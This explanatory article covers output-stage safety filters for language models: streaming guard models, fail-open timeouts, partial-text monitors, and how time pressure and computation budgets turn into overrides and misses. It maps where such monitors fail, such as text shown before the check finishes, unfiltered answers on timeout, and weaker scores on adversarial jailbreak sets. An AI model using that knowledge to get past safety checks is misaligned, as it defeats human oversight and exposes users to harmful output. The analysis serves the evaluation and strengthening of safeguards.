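# How time limits, confidence and fluency affect output-stage safety filters in language models

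## What an output-stage filter is and what it means to override one

An output-stage filter is any check that can stop, replace or correct a language model's answer while the model is writing it or afterward. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce text that is untrue or could help someone do harm. Developers therefore train the model to decline certain requests, and many add a second program that reads the answer and can block it.

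Filters work under conditions that vary from one answer to the next. A chat service may allow only a fraction of a second for a check. The model may be as confident in a wrong answer as it is in correct ones, or may word the mistake so fluently that nothing looks wrong. There is reason to worry that short time limits, high confidence or fluent writing lead filters to pass bad answers they would otherwise block. But a bad answer that gets through under these conditions does not prove that they were the cause, because the same filter might have passed it under easier conditions too.

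### Where a last check can sit

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The full answer therefore exists only after the last token is added, so a check must either work on a partial answer or wait for the complete one.

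The earliest check is refusal, in which the answering model itself declines a request, either because the request is harmful or because the model does not know the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced both kinds of refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the AI company Anthropic. They replaced part of the model with a network that is easier to interpret, then traced how its components, or "features", affect one another. A group of "can't answer" features appeared to be active by default in conversations with a user, and features that represent familiar people or topics suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" features were suppressed and the model answered "Basketball". With the unknown name Michael Batkin, they stayed active and the model apologised.

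Harmful requests lead to refusal by another route, in which features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, and these trigger the apology. This is roughly how the model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, so this is a partial account of one model, not a general account of refusal.

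Self-correction happens after the model has already written a mistake. For example, a model that writes that 17 times 6 is 112 and then adds "no, 102" has detected and corrected its own error. A confidence gate, by contrast, is a simple rule in the software around the model. It measures the model's confidence in its answer, using the token probabilities or how often repeated samples agree, and releases the answer only if that confidence is above a set level.

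A guard model is a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists, among others, Meta's Llama Guard series and WildGuard, which detects malicious intent in a user's query, risks in the response, and whether the response is a refusal. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) treats guards as a second safeguard behind the model's own refusals and distinguishes two ways of running them. In full detection the guard checks the complete answer, while in partial detection it checks the answer as it is generated and can cut it off midway. Partial detection matters for streaming, where users see an answer piece by piece while the model is still generating it.

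Some filters fall between refusal and a guard model. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, for example, describes small classifiers, or probes, that work from the answering model's internal states as it writes. An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare answers, also becomes a filter when an answer's release depends on the grade.

A block can take different forms. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for its Azure OpenAI service, a blocked answer normally comes back empty, but a streamed answer stops where the filter detected something. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes how a request to Claude Fable 5 can pass to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, after a classifier blocks it.

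### Threshold, miss rate and false alarm

Many filters compute a score and then turn it into a verdict. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the guard's first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe". The software compares the probability of "unsafe" with a threshold, τ, which the operator can set anywhere between 0 and 1. A lower τ makes the filter block at lower probabilities of "unsafe".

Any setting of τ produces two kinds of error. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, defines the miss rate as the share of harmful items that a moderator fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate as the share of harmless items that it flags. The miss rate is nearly useless on its own, because a filter that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. Hu tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on items from seven safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, missed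 only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

Installing or adjusting a filter also involves this trade-off. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put a filter called Jev in front of a small language model. Jev screened requests rather than answers, but the trade-off was the same. The share of 720 harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, while refusals of 250 harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. With a tiered version, which also reviewed the output for 8.1% of all prompts, the system answered 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues' streaming monitor cuts off an answer after detecting *k* harmful tokens, where *k* is adjustable. As they raised *k*, precision (the share of blocked answers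 that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, and the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

No general method eliminates both errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. The result doesn't show how often errors occur in practice, but it does mean that nobody should assume a filter was faultless before it was put under pressure.

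### Harmful answers and false answers

Here, a "wrong" answer can be harmful, meaning that it could help or encourage someone to do damage, or it can be false. Mixing up these two meanings causes a good deal of confusion. For example, clear instructions for a crime may be accurate in every detail, while an incorrect date for a peace treaty hurts hardly anyone.

Filters usually check for either harm or factual error, not both. Microsoft's main classifiers cover four categories of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A separate, optional check, which Microsoft calls groundedness detection, tests whether an answer agrees with source documents the user has supplied. If an answer with the wrong treaty date passes the four harm classifiers, they have not failed and no pressure has overridden them, because nobody built them to check dates. Self-correction, confidence gates and refusals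 for lack of knowledge address factual error, and an LLM judge can check for either harm or error, depending on its instructions.

A filter may also cover only some types of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several classifiers that run at the same time, each for a specific type of harm. Hu found that the guard model ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items. Its policy covers only four harm types, and it missed most of the harms in one benchmark with a much broader list. These misses are real failures from the user's point of view, but they aren't evidence about the effects of time, confidence or fluency, since the same items would have passed on any day and in any wording.

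Some answers are both harmful and false, such as a wrong dose for a medicine. Whether such an answer counts as a failure depends on the filter. A model that guesses the dose has failed to refuse, but a hate-speech classifier that lets the answer through has worked correctly.

### Override, miss and the matched test

An override occurs when pressure causes a filter to pass content it would otherwise have stopped. A miss, in the narrow sense, occurs when the filter would have passed the bad content even without the pressure. The usual miss rate counts both, because it includes every bad answer that gets through.

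Separating them requires a matched test, which keeps the content fixed and changes only the pressure. To test time, the experimenter gives the filter the same text with a longer limit. To test confidence, the experimenter keeps the claim and lowers the confidence behind it. To test fluency, the experimenter rewrites the same error in plainer prose. In a variant for self-correction, the experimenter presents the model's own error as another speaker's and checks whether the model now catches it.

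*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, though with a different pressure. The team collected about 54,000 responses to harmful queries and had five guard models label each response twice, once with only the query and response, and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added, as might happen in a system that looks up documents before answering. The verdict flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, with rates from 5% to 15% depending on the guard. The team checked 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% went from right to wrong, while about a third went the other way. The 64% are not necessarily all overrides, because a newly wrong verdict can also be a false alarm on a harmless response.

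Suppose a filter checks 100 bad answers. It stops 80 of them without pressure and 60 with pressure, so 40 get through under pressure. If the 60 are all among the original 80, then 20 of the 40 are overrides, because the filter stopped them without pressure, and the other 20 are misses, because they pass with or without pressure.

The raw failure rate of 40% doesn't show how many failures are misses and how many are overrides. A filter that stops 60 of the 100 both with and without pressure fails on 40% under pressure, and all of those failures are misses. A filter that stops all 100 without pressure but only 60 with it has the same failure rate under pressure, but all of its failures are overrides. A faster guard or a longer time limit would not help the first filter but might completely fix the second.

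Two failure rates, one for each condition, are better than one but still fall short. The 60 need not sit inside the 80. Pressure might cause the filter to stop some answers that it used to pass, and then more than 20 overrides hide behind the same totals:

| Fate of the 100 bad answers | The 60 lie inside the 80 | The 60 and the 80 overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in both conditions | 60 | 40 |
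| Stopped only without pressure (overrides) | 20 | 40 |
| Stopped only with pressure | 0 | 20 |
| Stopped in neither condition (misses) | 20 | 0 |

So the number of overrides lies anywhere from 20 to 40. This is a known problem in the theory of causation. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a given cause, in cases where both cause and outcome did occur. Here that is the share of failures under pressure that are overrides. Write *F* for the failure rate with pressure and *F*₀ for the rate without it. When the experimenter assigns the pressure, so that nothing else differs between the conditions, their bounds become

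(*F* − *F*₀) / *F* ≤ share of overrides ≤ min(*F*, 1 − *F*₀) / *F*

The lower bound is never below zero. With *F* = 0.4 and *F*₀ = 0.2, the share of failures that are overrides lies between 0.5 and 1, which gives the same 20 to 40. The lower bound implies that whenever the failure rate at least doubles, at least half of the failures are overrides. The share equals the lower bound only under an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, which here means that pressure never helps the filter.

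The flips in both directions that She and colleagues found suggest that this assumption isn't safe, and results from other paired experiments on language models vary between comparisons. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports how often the model Claude Opus 5 rejected 40 flawed engineering items under different conditions. In one comparison the rejection rates were nearly identical, at 50% and 47.5%, but the model rejected six items only under the first condition and five only under the second. In another comparison the rates were 97.5% and 47.5%, and under the first condition the model rejected every item it rejected under the second, plus 20 more. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores were within 0.6 percentage points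 of each other, but 9.1% of items went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Singh chose this case because it is easy to read, and notes that it is also the most extreme of eight, so it isn't a typical result.

Tian and Pearl needed bounds because in medicine or law nobody can observe the same person both with and without the exposure. With software, an experimenter can run the same text through the same filter under both conditions and fill in the four cells of the table directly, provided the study reports results for each item and not only totals.

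If a filter samples its verdicts at random, some will flip between two runs even when the pressure doesn't change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Measuring the sampling noise for a given filter requires repeating the unpressured run. Hu repeated 25 combinations of model and benchmark with three random seeds, and the error rates hardly changed because the models always gave their most probable verdict. She et al. also ran their guards without random sampling, so chance is a poor explanation for the flips they saw in 8.4% of cases.

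A careful matched test includes good answers too. A filter that stops fewer bad answers under pressure may have become worse at telling bad from good, or it may simply block less of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use for the same problem in people, puts a number on each:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

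A hit is a bad answer that the filter blocks, and *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Discriminability, *d*′, rises as the filter separates bad answers from good ones more cleanly. The criterion, *c*, rises as the filter becomes more reluctant to block. Suppose that before the pressure, the filter in the example blocked 80% of bad answers and raised false alarms on 20% of good ones, which makes *d*′ about 1.7. If hits drop to 60% while false alarms stay at 20%, *d*′ falls to about 1.1 and the filter has lost some of its ability to discriminate. If hits drop to 60% and false alarms drop to about 8%, *d*′ stays at about 1.7 and the pressure has acted like a higher threshold. Individual answers are overridden in both cases, but lowering the threshold would undo the change only in the second.

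Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to refusals. They kept the requests fixed for each of 13 models and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Prompts that urged refusal produced an average criterion of 0.30, against 0.55 for prompts that urged a direct answer, and the difference had the same direction in all 13 models. Effects on *d*′ were smaller and varied from model to model. The three newest commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence on them is thin. Still, a system prompt is a mild form of pressure, and here it mostly changed the models' willingness to refuse. This result does not show whether time, confidence and fluency act the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the same scoring for checks on truth, counting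 the rejection of an error as a hit and the rejection of a correct answer as a false alarm.

### Three awkward cases

These definitions are harder to apply to real systems. When a service streams its answers, the guard's verdict may arrive after the reader has finished reading. Li and colleagues point out that full detection has this effect when a service displays text immediately, because the harmful output leaks before the service withdraws it. A study that scored only the guard's labels would record a success, since the label was correct, even though the reader saw the text. "Stopped" therefore has to mean that the text did not reach the reader, and the fair comparison is with the same answer held back until the verdict is in. If the guard then blocks it, releasing the text early caused the override, although the guard model made no mistake.

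A filter can also fail to run. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message saying so. Engineers call this fail-open design; a fail-closed system would withhold the answer. When an answer gets through because the filter ran out of time, the experimenter can run the filter on the same text with a longer limit. If the filter then blocks the text, the failure was an override; if it passes the text, the failure was a miss. Outages should be counted separately, because more time would not have helped and the filter never evaluated the text.

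The confidence gate is the hardest case because it uses confidence as its input by design. A gate set at 80% passes a false answer that the model favours at 95%, but would block the same answer at 60%. Read literally, the definition would make every confident error that passes a gate an override, and the term would no longer distinguish overrides from ordinary misses. It seems better to require that a pressure be something other than the evidence the filter is meant to rely on. Confidence is the only evidence a gate has, so a confident falsehood that gets past it is a miss. The fault lies in the model's calibration, the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right. A guard model or an LLM judge should base its verdict on what the answer contains, so a self-assured tone that changes the verdict by itself counts as an override.

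## Time limits on the filter

A service that wants to answer faster can save time on its filter at several points. It can show text to the reader before the guard model returns a verdict, or ask for the verdict early, when only the opening of the answer exists. It can also run a guard that does less computation for each verdict. These savings lead to different failures. A late verdict may be correct and still useless, because the reader already has the text. A verdict on the opening may be wrong because the model has not yet written the harmful part. A guard that does little computation may have the whole answer in front of it and misjudge it anyway. (A deadline in an agent's instructions is a separate matter, since it acts on the model that writes the answer.)

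### Showing text before the check is done

When a model streams its answer, either the filter delays the text or the user sees text before the filter has checked it. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a 2024 guide to its Azure OpenAI service, describes both arrangements. In the default mode, the service buffers part of the answer and runs the filter on it. It then sends that part to the user or blocks it and returns an error, and repeats the process until the answer ends. The user gets the answer in blocks instead of word by word, but sees only text that has passed the filter.

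The other mode, the Asynchronous Filter, has no buffer. The service sends each token to the user immediately while the filter checks the text in the background. From time to time, the service also sends a message containing only the filter's results for a range of characters that the user already has. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream. In 2024 Microsoft guaranteed that the service would signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, which is a long paragraph of English. In the guide's sample exchange, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter for copyrighted text stops the stream after a single check of about 990 characters.

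Microsoft described this mode as faster but less safe, and offered it only to customers it had approved for modified filtering. It advised them to redact text once the filter flagged it. It also warned that its Customer Copyright Commitment might not cover copyrighted text that was flagged only in retrospect, so customers could bear some of the legal risk when the filter flagged text late.

Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for running language models, has the same two modes. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock by default holds back one or more chunks of the answer until the scan is complete. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, and the filter can block only the chunks that follow a detection. This mode doesn't support masking (replacing sensitive details such as a phone number with a placeholder), presumably because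 the filter can't change text that has already been sent.

OpenAI's library of guardrails for developers has an even more cautious default. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the library doesn't stream unless the developer turns streaming on, so every check finishes before the user sees any of the answer. With streaming on, checks of the user's request still run first, but checks of the answer run while it is being displayed. OpenAI warns that content that violates the guardrails may briefly appear, and recommends streaming for low-risk applications where speed matters.

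The exception is NVIDIA, whose NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets developers place checks, or "rails", around a model. A developer has to switch on streaming for output checks. By default, the software then collects a chunk of 200 tokens, sends it to the user, and only then checks it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. If a chunk fails the check, the stream ends with an error message, but the user keeps what has already arrived. The filter also receives the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, to help it with sentences that straddle two chunks. The developer can reverse the order with one setting, so that no blocked chunk reaches the user.

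Sending a chunk of text before checking it shortens the reader's wait for the first text by the length of one check. For example, if a model writes 80 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes 2.5 seconds to fill. With a 0.3-second check, the reader waits 2.5 seconds in NVIDIA's default mode, which sends the chunk first, and 2.8 seconds if the check comes first. If the first chunk contains harmful text, the default mode shows the reader all 200 tokens and the check stops the stream 0.3 seconds later, while checking first shows none of them. In a fully asynchronous service, where tokens keep flowing during the check, the model adds another 24 tokens in that time, so up to 224 are visible when the stream stops.

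| Arrangement | Wait for first text, 200-token chunks | Tokens visible at the stop | Wait for first text, 50-token chunks | Tokens visible at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens appear as the model writes them, check runs alongside | almost none | 224 | almost none | 74 |
| Chunk appears, then the check runs (NVIDIA's default order) | 2.5 s | 200 | 0.6 s | 50 |
| Check runs, then the chunk appears | 2.8 s | 0 | 0.9 s | 0 |

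With these numbers, sending text before checking it looks like a poor tradeoff. It exposes a whole unchecked chunk to save 0.3 seconds, because most of the wait comes from filling the buffer. Checking 50-token chunks before showing them gets text to the reader in 0.9 seconds, far sooner than the default with 200-token chunks, without exposing any unchecked text. The tradeoff changes if the check is slow. If each check took three seconds, checking first would add that much to the wait, and with 50-token chunks the model would write text several times faster than the filter could check it.

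Small chunks also have drawbacks, because they require more checks and give the filter less text each time. In NVIDIA's default configuration, an 800-token answer needs four checks, and the filter gets at most 250 tokens per check, counting the overlap. In the low-latency configuration that NVIDIA suggests, with 50-token chunks and an overlap of 20, the same answer needs 16 checks of at most 70 tokens each. NVIDIA's configuration for maximum safety uses 300-token chunks with an overlap of 75, and checks each chunk before the user sees it. An operator who shortens the chunks to limit exposure may therefore end up with a filter that has only fragments to judge.

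A harmful passage counts as an override if the filter flags it only after it is displayed, so late verdicts are the easiest effect of time pressure to measure. An operator can count them from its logs by comparing the position of each flagged passage with how much text the user had received when the stream stopped.

### When no verdict comes back

Sometimes the filter returns no result because it has crashed or run out of time. When this happens, Microsoft's Azure service fails open, meaning that it returns the answer unfiltered. Microsoft's 2024 guide and the version online in April 2026 both describe this behaviour. The answer comes with an error object but also with the ordinary status code for success, so a program that checks only the status code will treat the answer as if it had been filtered.

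Both versions advise developers to look for the error object, and a developer who withholds every answer that contains one in effect makes the system fail closed. However, the field containing the error is named "content_filter_result" in the 2024 guide and "content_filter_results" in the 2026 version, so code that follows the older text may check the wrong field. The streaming guides from NVIDIA, AWS and OpenAI don't specify what happens to an answer when a check fails to return.

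Failing open can be defensible when timeouts are rare and random. For example, a service might produce a million answers a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, with a filter that times out on one answer in 1,000. If the timeouts are random, failing open releases about one unchecked harmful answer a day, while failing closed withholds that answer along with 999 harmless ones. A filter that misses 8% of harmful answers lets through about 80 a day when it is working normally, so the timeouts add little to the total.

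But this calculation depends on timeouts being rare and random. During a complete one-hour outage, about 42 harmful answers would pass unchecked. If the filter is slower on harmful answers than on harmless ones, the unchecked answers will include a disproportionate number of harmful ones. An operator can check for this by running the filter on the unchecked answers later, without a time limit.

### Judging an answer from its opening

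A filter that has to keep pace with a stream must decide before the answer is complete. Studies of such filters mostly report results as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision, *P*, and recall, *R*, which is the share of harmful answers that the filter flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a filter checks 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, catches 80 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones, its precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is its F1. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is only 0.67. Researchers often multiply the score by 100. Macro-F1 is an average of several F1 scores, but papers differ in which scores they average. Li and colleagues average the F1 for detecting harmful answers with the F1 for recognising harmless ones.

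Their experiments come close to a matched test for partial text. They trained four ordinary guards on complete answers and then used each in two ways. In one, the guard judged the whole answer once. In the other, it judged the answer again after every new token, always from the text so far, and the system stopped the answer after a set number of harmful verdicts. The guard and the answers were the same in both conditions. Only the way the text arrived was different:

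| Guard | Macro-F1, whole text → piece by piece | Harmful answers caught (%) | Harmless answers passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.4 → 93.2 | 96.0 → 96.5 | 96.9 → 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7 → 88.8 | 94.5 → 90.6 | 96.8 → 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2 → 87.8 | 98.3 → 98.7 | 98.2 → 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 → 78.6 | 92.3 → 98.4 | 93.3 → 63.2 |

All four guards did worse on partial text, mostly because they raised more false alarms. The largest, Qwen2.5-7B, caught more harmful answers than it did on complete text, but also cut off over a third of the harmless ones. It became somewhat worse at telling harmful from harmless text (its signal-detection *d*′ fell from about 2.9 to 2.5) and blocked text much more readily (its criterion moved from about 0 to −0.9).

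This is because a guard that checks an answer piece by piece still judges the complete answer in its last verdict, and its earlier verdicts give it many more chances to flag harm. If one harmful verdict is enough to stop an answer, the guard catches everything it would have caught by checking only the complete answer. It can miss some of those cases only when the rule requires several harmful verdicts, as the researchers' rule could. They chose the required number for each guard, from one to ten, by its F1 score on separate data.

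Of the four guards, only Qwen2.5-0.5B caught fewer harmful answers when it checked them piece by piece. Its miss rate rose from 5.5% to 9.4%, so by Tian and Pearl's bounds, at least 42% of its failures on partial text were overrides. For the other three guards, the lower bound from the totals is zero.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the guard may have reacted mainly to the topic, as it had only a few opening words to go on. Its results were close to those of a rule that ignores the answer and flags every reply to a harmful request. In the researchers' dataset, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers were replies to harmful requests, as were 6,091 of the 16,245 harmless answers, so this rule would catch 98.8% of the harmful answers and pass 62.5% of the harmless ones. The guard caught 98.4% and passed 63.2%, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

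To close the gap, Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, a guard trained on partial text. This required labels for individual words, which no suitable dataset had. They first tried asking a capable language model to point out the harmful words, and comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one, but both methods gave poor results. Instead, they had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful words. The resulting dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 requests with answers. Harmful words make up about a third of the harmful answers and are spread fairly evenly throughout.

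During training, the monitor scores each token and also judges the whole answer. A penalty pushes these judgments to agree, so that an answer judged harmful must contain at least one token judged harmful. This is meant to make the token scores reflect whether the answer is becoming harmful. In use, the monitor relies only on the token scores and counts harmful tokens against the adjustable limit, *k*. The largest version caught 97.2% of the harmful answers with the penalty and 92.4% without it.

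The monitor reached a macro-F1 of 95.6, 97.9 or 97.5, depending on its size. It stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and caught about half of them within the first 10%. These scores are close to those of the ordinary guards on complete text. The medium-sized monitor scored slightly below its full-text counterpart, at 97.9 against 98.2. The largest monitor beat its full-text counterpart by 97.5 to 92.8, but that counterpart did worse than all three smaller guards, so this result is weak evidence about the merits of partial text.

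Most of the loss on partial text therefore came from using a guard trained only on complete answers, and suitable training can recover nearly all of it, at least on this dataset. The 18% figure is harder to apply to ordinary use. Only 160 of the harmful answers in FineHarm followed a harmless request, so the request was nearly always a warning sign. If an answer starts harmlessly and turns harmful halfway through, a filter cannot detect the harm from the first fifth.

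Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, take the idea of judging where an answer is heading further. Most streaming guards learn to detect the point at which a text has become harmful. Their guard, StreamGuard, instead estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be:

*V*(*x*, *y*≤*t*) = E[*O*(*x*, *y*≤*t* + continuation)]

Here *x* is the request, *y*≤*t* is the answer up to token *t*, and *O* is a score between 0 and 1 that a safety judge gives to a completed answer. E is the average over likely continuations. If an answer opens by offering instructions for a weapon but hasn't given any yet, a detector may pass it. StreamGuard should give that opening a high score, because most ways of finishing the sentence would be harmful.

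The researchers made StreamGuard's training data by having four language models each write four continuations of every partial answer. An existing guard, Qwen3Guard, scored the 16 completed answers, and the average score became the target. If Qwen3Guard rated 12 fully harmful and four harmless, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard learned to predict this number from the partial answer alone, so it doesn't need to write continuations when in use. The researchers counted an answer as harmful after two unsafe predictions in a row.

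StreamGuard was tested on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. Its largest version flagged the harm by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, flagged it late in 2.5% and missed it in 4.9%. A streaming version of Qwen3Guard of similar size, which detects harm instead of forecasting it, was on time in 89.9% of cases, late in 2.2% and missed the harm in 7.9%. The two guards flagged nearly the same share of harmless answers in a test built to provoke false alarms (4.5% and 4.6%), so StreamGuard's improvement didn't come from blocking more freely.

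An alarm counted as "on time" can still come at the end of the harmful sentence, after the reader has seen it, unless the service holds text back. In 91% of the test cases, the harmful sentence was the first one in the answer, so this test, like FineHarm, barely covers answers that turn harmful late. Forecasting may be weak on those answers. If most continuations of a text are harmless, the forecast is low, and it stays low until the text turns harmful.

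Changing how the 16 scores are combined also shifts the balance between speed and false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues trained the guard on the worst continuation instead of the average, it raised the alarm on time in 95.1% of cases, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Training on the mildest continuation lowered false alarms to 4.1% and on-time alarms to 82.5%.

StreamGuard largely solves the problem of late verdicts. The guards in the study took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds for each decision. At 80 tokens a second, the model needs 12.5 milliseconds to write a token, so the verdict on one token would be ready before the next appears. The remaining problem is the accuracy lost by judging incomplete text. Across six standard benchmarks, StreamGuard's average F1 was 81.9, compared with 83.6 for the full-text version of Qwen3Guard and 80.4 for its streaming version. The two versions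 of Qwen3Guard had different training, so the 3.2-point gap between them is only a rough estimate of this loss.

### How much computation a verdict needs

A filter may have little time to check an answer even when it has the complete text. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs before and after its customer-facing agents. Both checks must finish before anything moves on, so they add to the customer's wait. The team considered giving a general-purpose language model a description of the agent's job and asking it to judge each message. They argued that running a medium or large reasoning model on every request would take too long, and built a lighter filter around lists of what the agent should and should not handle.

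Uber reports that the deployed system meets its latency budget. On the company's own benchmark, the filter wrongly approved 4.7% of the cases it should have blocked, compared with 25.0% for a generic filter based on a language model. The time limit determined which filter Uber built before deployment, so a longer deadline now would not change that filter's verdicts. Any accuracy lost to the limit is the difference between this filter and a slower one that Uber chose not to run. The comparison with the generic filter suggests that a narrow, well-specified task can make up for a good deal of missing computation.

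A cleaner test varies the computation within a single guard. The most thorough guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, which improves accuracy but is slow. GuardReasoner-8B generates about 289 tokens for each case. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) tried to keep the accuracy without the written reasoning. A language model normally turns its internal state into a token, then takes that token as its next input. Their guard, CoLaGuard, skips the token for a few steps and instead takes as input its internal state blended with its prediction of the next token. The researchers first trained it to write out its reasoning in full, then replaced the written reasoning in stages with these latent steps, until six of them replaced the whole explanation.

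They then cut the number of silent steps in the finished guard and measured its macro-F1, here an average over ten tests, five with requests and five with answers. With no silent steps, the guard took 236 milliseconds per case and scored 80.92. Two steps raised the score to 82.31 and four to 82.43. With all six, it took 342 milliseconds and scored 83.78. GuardReasoner-8B scored almost the same, 83.77, but took about 4,400 milliseconds. Llama Guard 3, which outputs a verdict without reasoning, took 111 milliseconds and scored 75.55.

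On these averages, computation has sharply diminishing returns. Cutting the time from 4,400 to 342 milliseconds did not lower the average, and cutting it further to 236 lowered it by less than three points. Training mattered more than computation time, since CoLaGuard with no silent steps scored more than five points higher than Llama Guard 3.

The sweep comes close to a matched test because the guard and the cases stayed the same. But the guard had learned to use six steps and had not trained with fewer, so a guard built for zero steps might do better. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran that kind of comparison with a similar guard, training one version of the same model to use silent steps and another to answer directly. At the largest size, the version with silent steps scored 85.02 and the direct version 82.95. The gap of about two points is similar to what Sai and colleagues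 found, which makes it more believable that the extra steps help.

The times in the two studies are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues processed eight cases together and measured 59 milliseconds per case for CoLaGuard and 792 for GuardReasoner-8B, far less than the 342 and 4,400 in the earlier study. In both studies, the slower guard took about 13 times as long as the faster one. Under a fixed time limit, hardware and traffic can therefore matter as much as the choice of guard.

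### Hard cases behind a good average

A loss of two or three points in overall accuracy can come from a much larger loss on hard cases. If hard cases make up 5% of a test and accuracy on them falls by 40 points, overall accuracy drops by only two points. Extra computation should help most on these cases, because a quick check is enough for the easy ones.

Sai and colleagues report only averages for their sweep, so the sweep can't settle the question. Their full results show that filters with equal averages can have different strengths. CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner-8B tied overall, but CoLaGuard was 3.5 points worse on ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, and three points better on the answers in the WildGuardTest benchmark.

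Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by running both guards on 3,095 adversarial examples, which people or programs had written to mislead a model's safety measures. Most came from a collection called WildJailbreak. Although the two guards look interchangeable on standard tests, GuardReasoner-8B scored 96.60 on WildJailbreak and CoLaGuard-8B scored 88.47. On the adversarial part of WildGuardTest, CoLaGuard was slightly ahead, by 86.53 to 85.32.

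The evidence doesn't support blaming the missing computation, because the two guards also had different training. RealGuard, built by Liu and colleagues, also uses silent steps, but fewer than CoLaGuard. Its largest version averaged 1.6 steps per case across the standard tests and still scored 95.65 on WildJailbreak, so a guard can evidently do well on these cases with little computation. RealGuard started out as a copy of GuardReasoner and may have inherited its strength on them.

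Comparing RealGuard with the GuardReasoner model it came from is therefore fairer, although RealGuard had additional training:

| Size of both guards | Standard tests, GuardReasoner → RealGuard | Adversarial examples, GuardReasoner → RealGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 81.67 → 82.88 | 92.01 → 89.22 |
| 3 billion parameters | 82.52 → 84.28 | 93.97 → 94.05 |
| 8 billion parameters | 83.95 → 84.91 | 93.64 → 92.60 |

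The adversarial scores are higher overall, probably because most of those examples are harmful, which makes high precision easy. All three guard sizes improved on the standard tests. On the adversarial examples, the smallest guard lost almost three points and the largest lost one, while the middle one stayed level. An operator who looked only at the standard tests would have seen a faster guard with better scores and missed the losses. These losses are modest, far smaller than the collapse in the invented example. The adversarial examples are also mostly requests, so they are indirect evidence about filters that check answers.

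If hard cases need more computation, a guard could use the extra computation only on them. RealGuard tries to do this by estimating, after each silent step, the probability that it has reasoned enough. It stops when that probability passes 0.7, or after six steps. For the middle-sized version, Liu and colleagues found that one step was enough on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests, while requests from the benchmark HarmBench benefited from four. Yet the guard used 4.1 steps on average for the first set and 4.7 for the second. The stopping rule saved time overall but hardly distinguished the two sets. An operator who passes only uncertain cases to a slower check has the same problem, since this helps only if the first filter has low confidence on the cases it gets wrong.

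## Time pressure on the model that gives the answer

The model that writes the answer can also be under time pressure. In that case, the filter is the model's own ability to refuse. A chatbot can refuse a harmful request, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools) can refuse a forbidden step.

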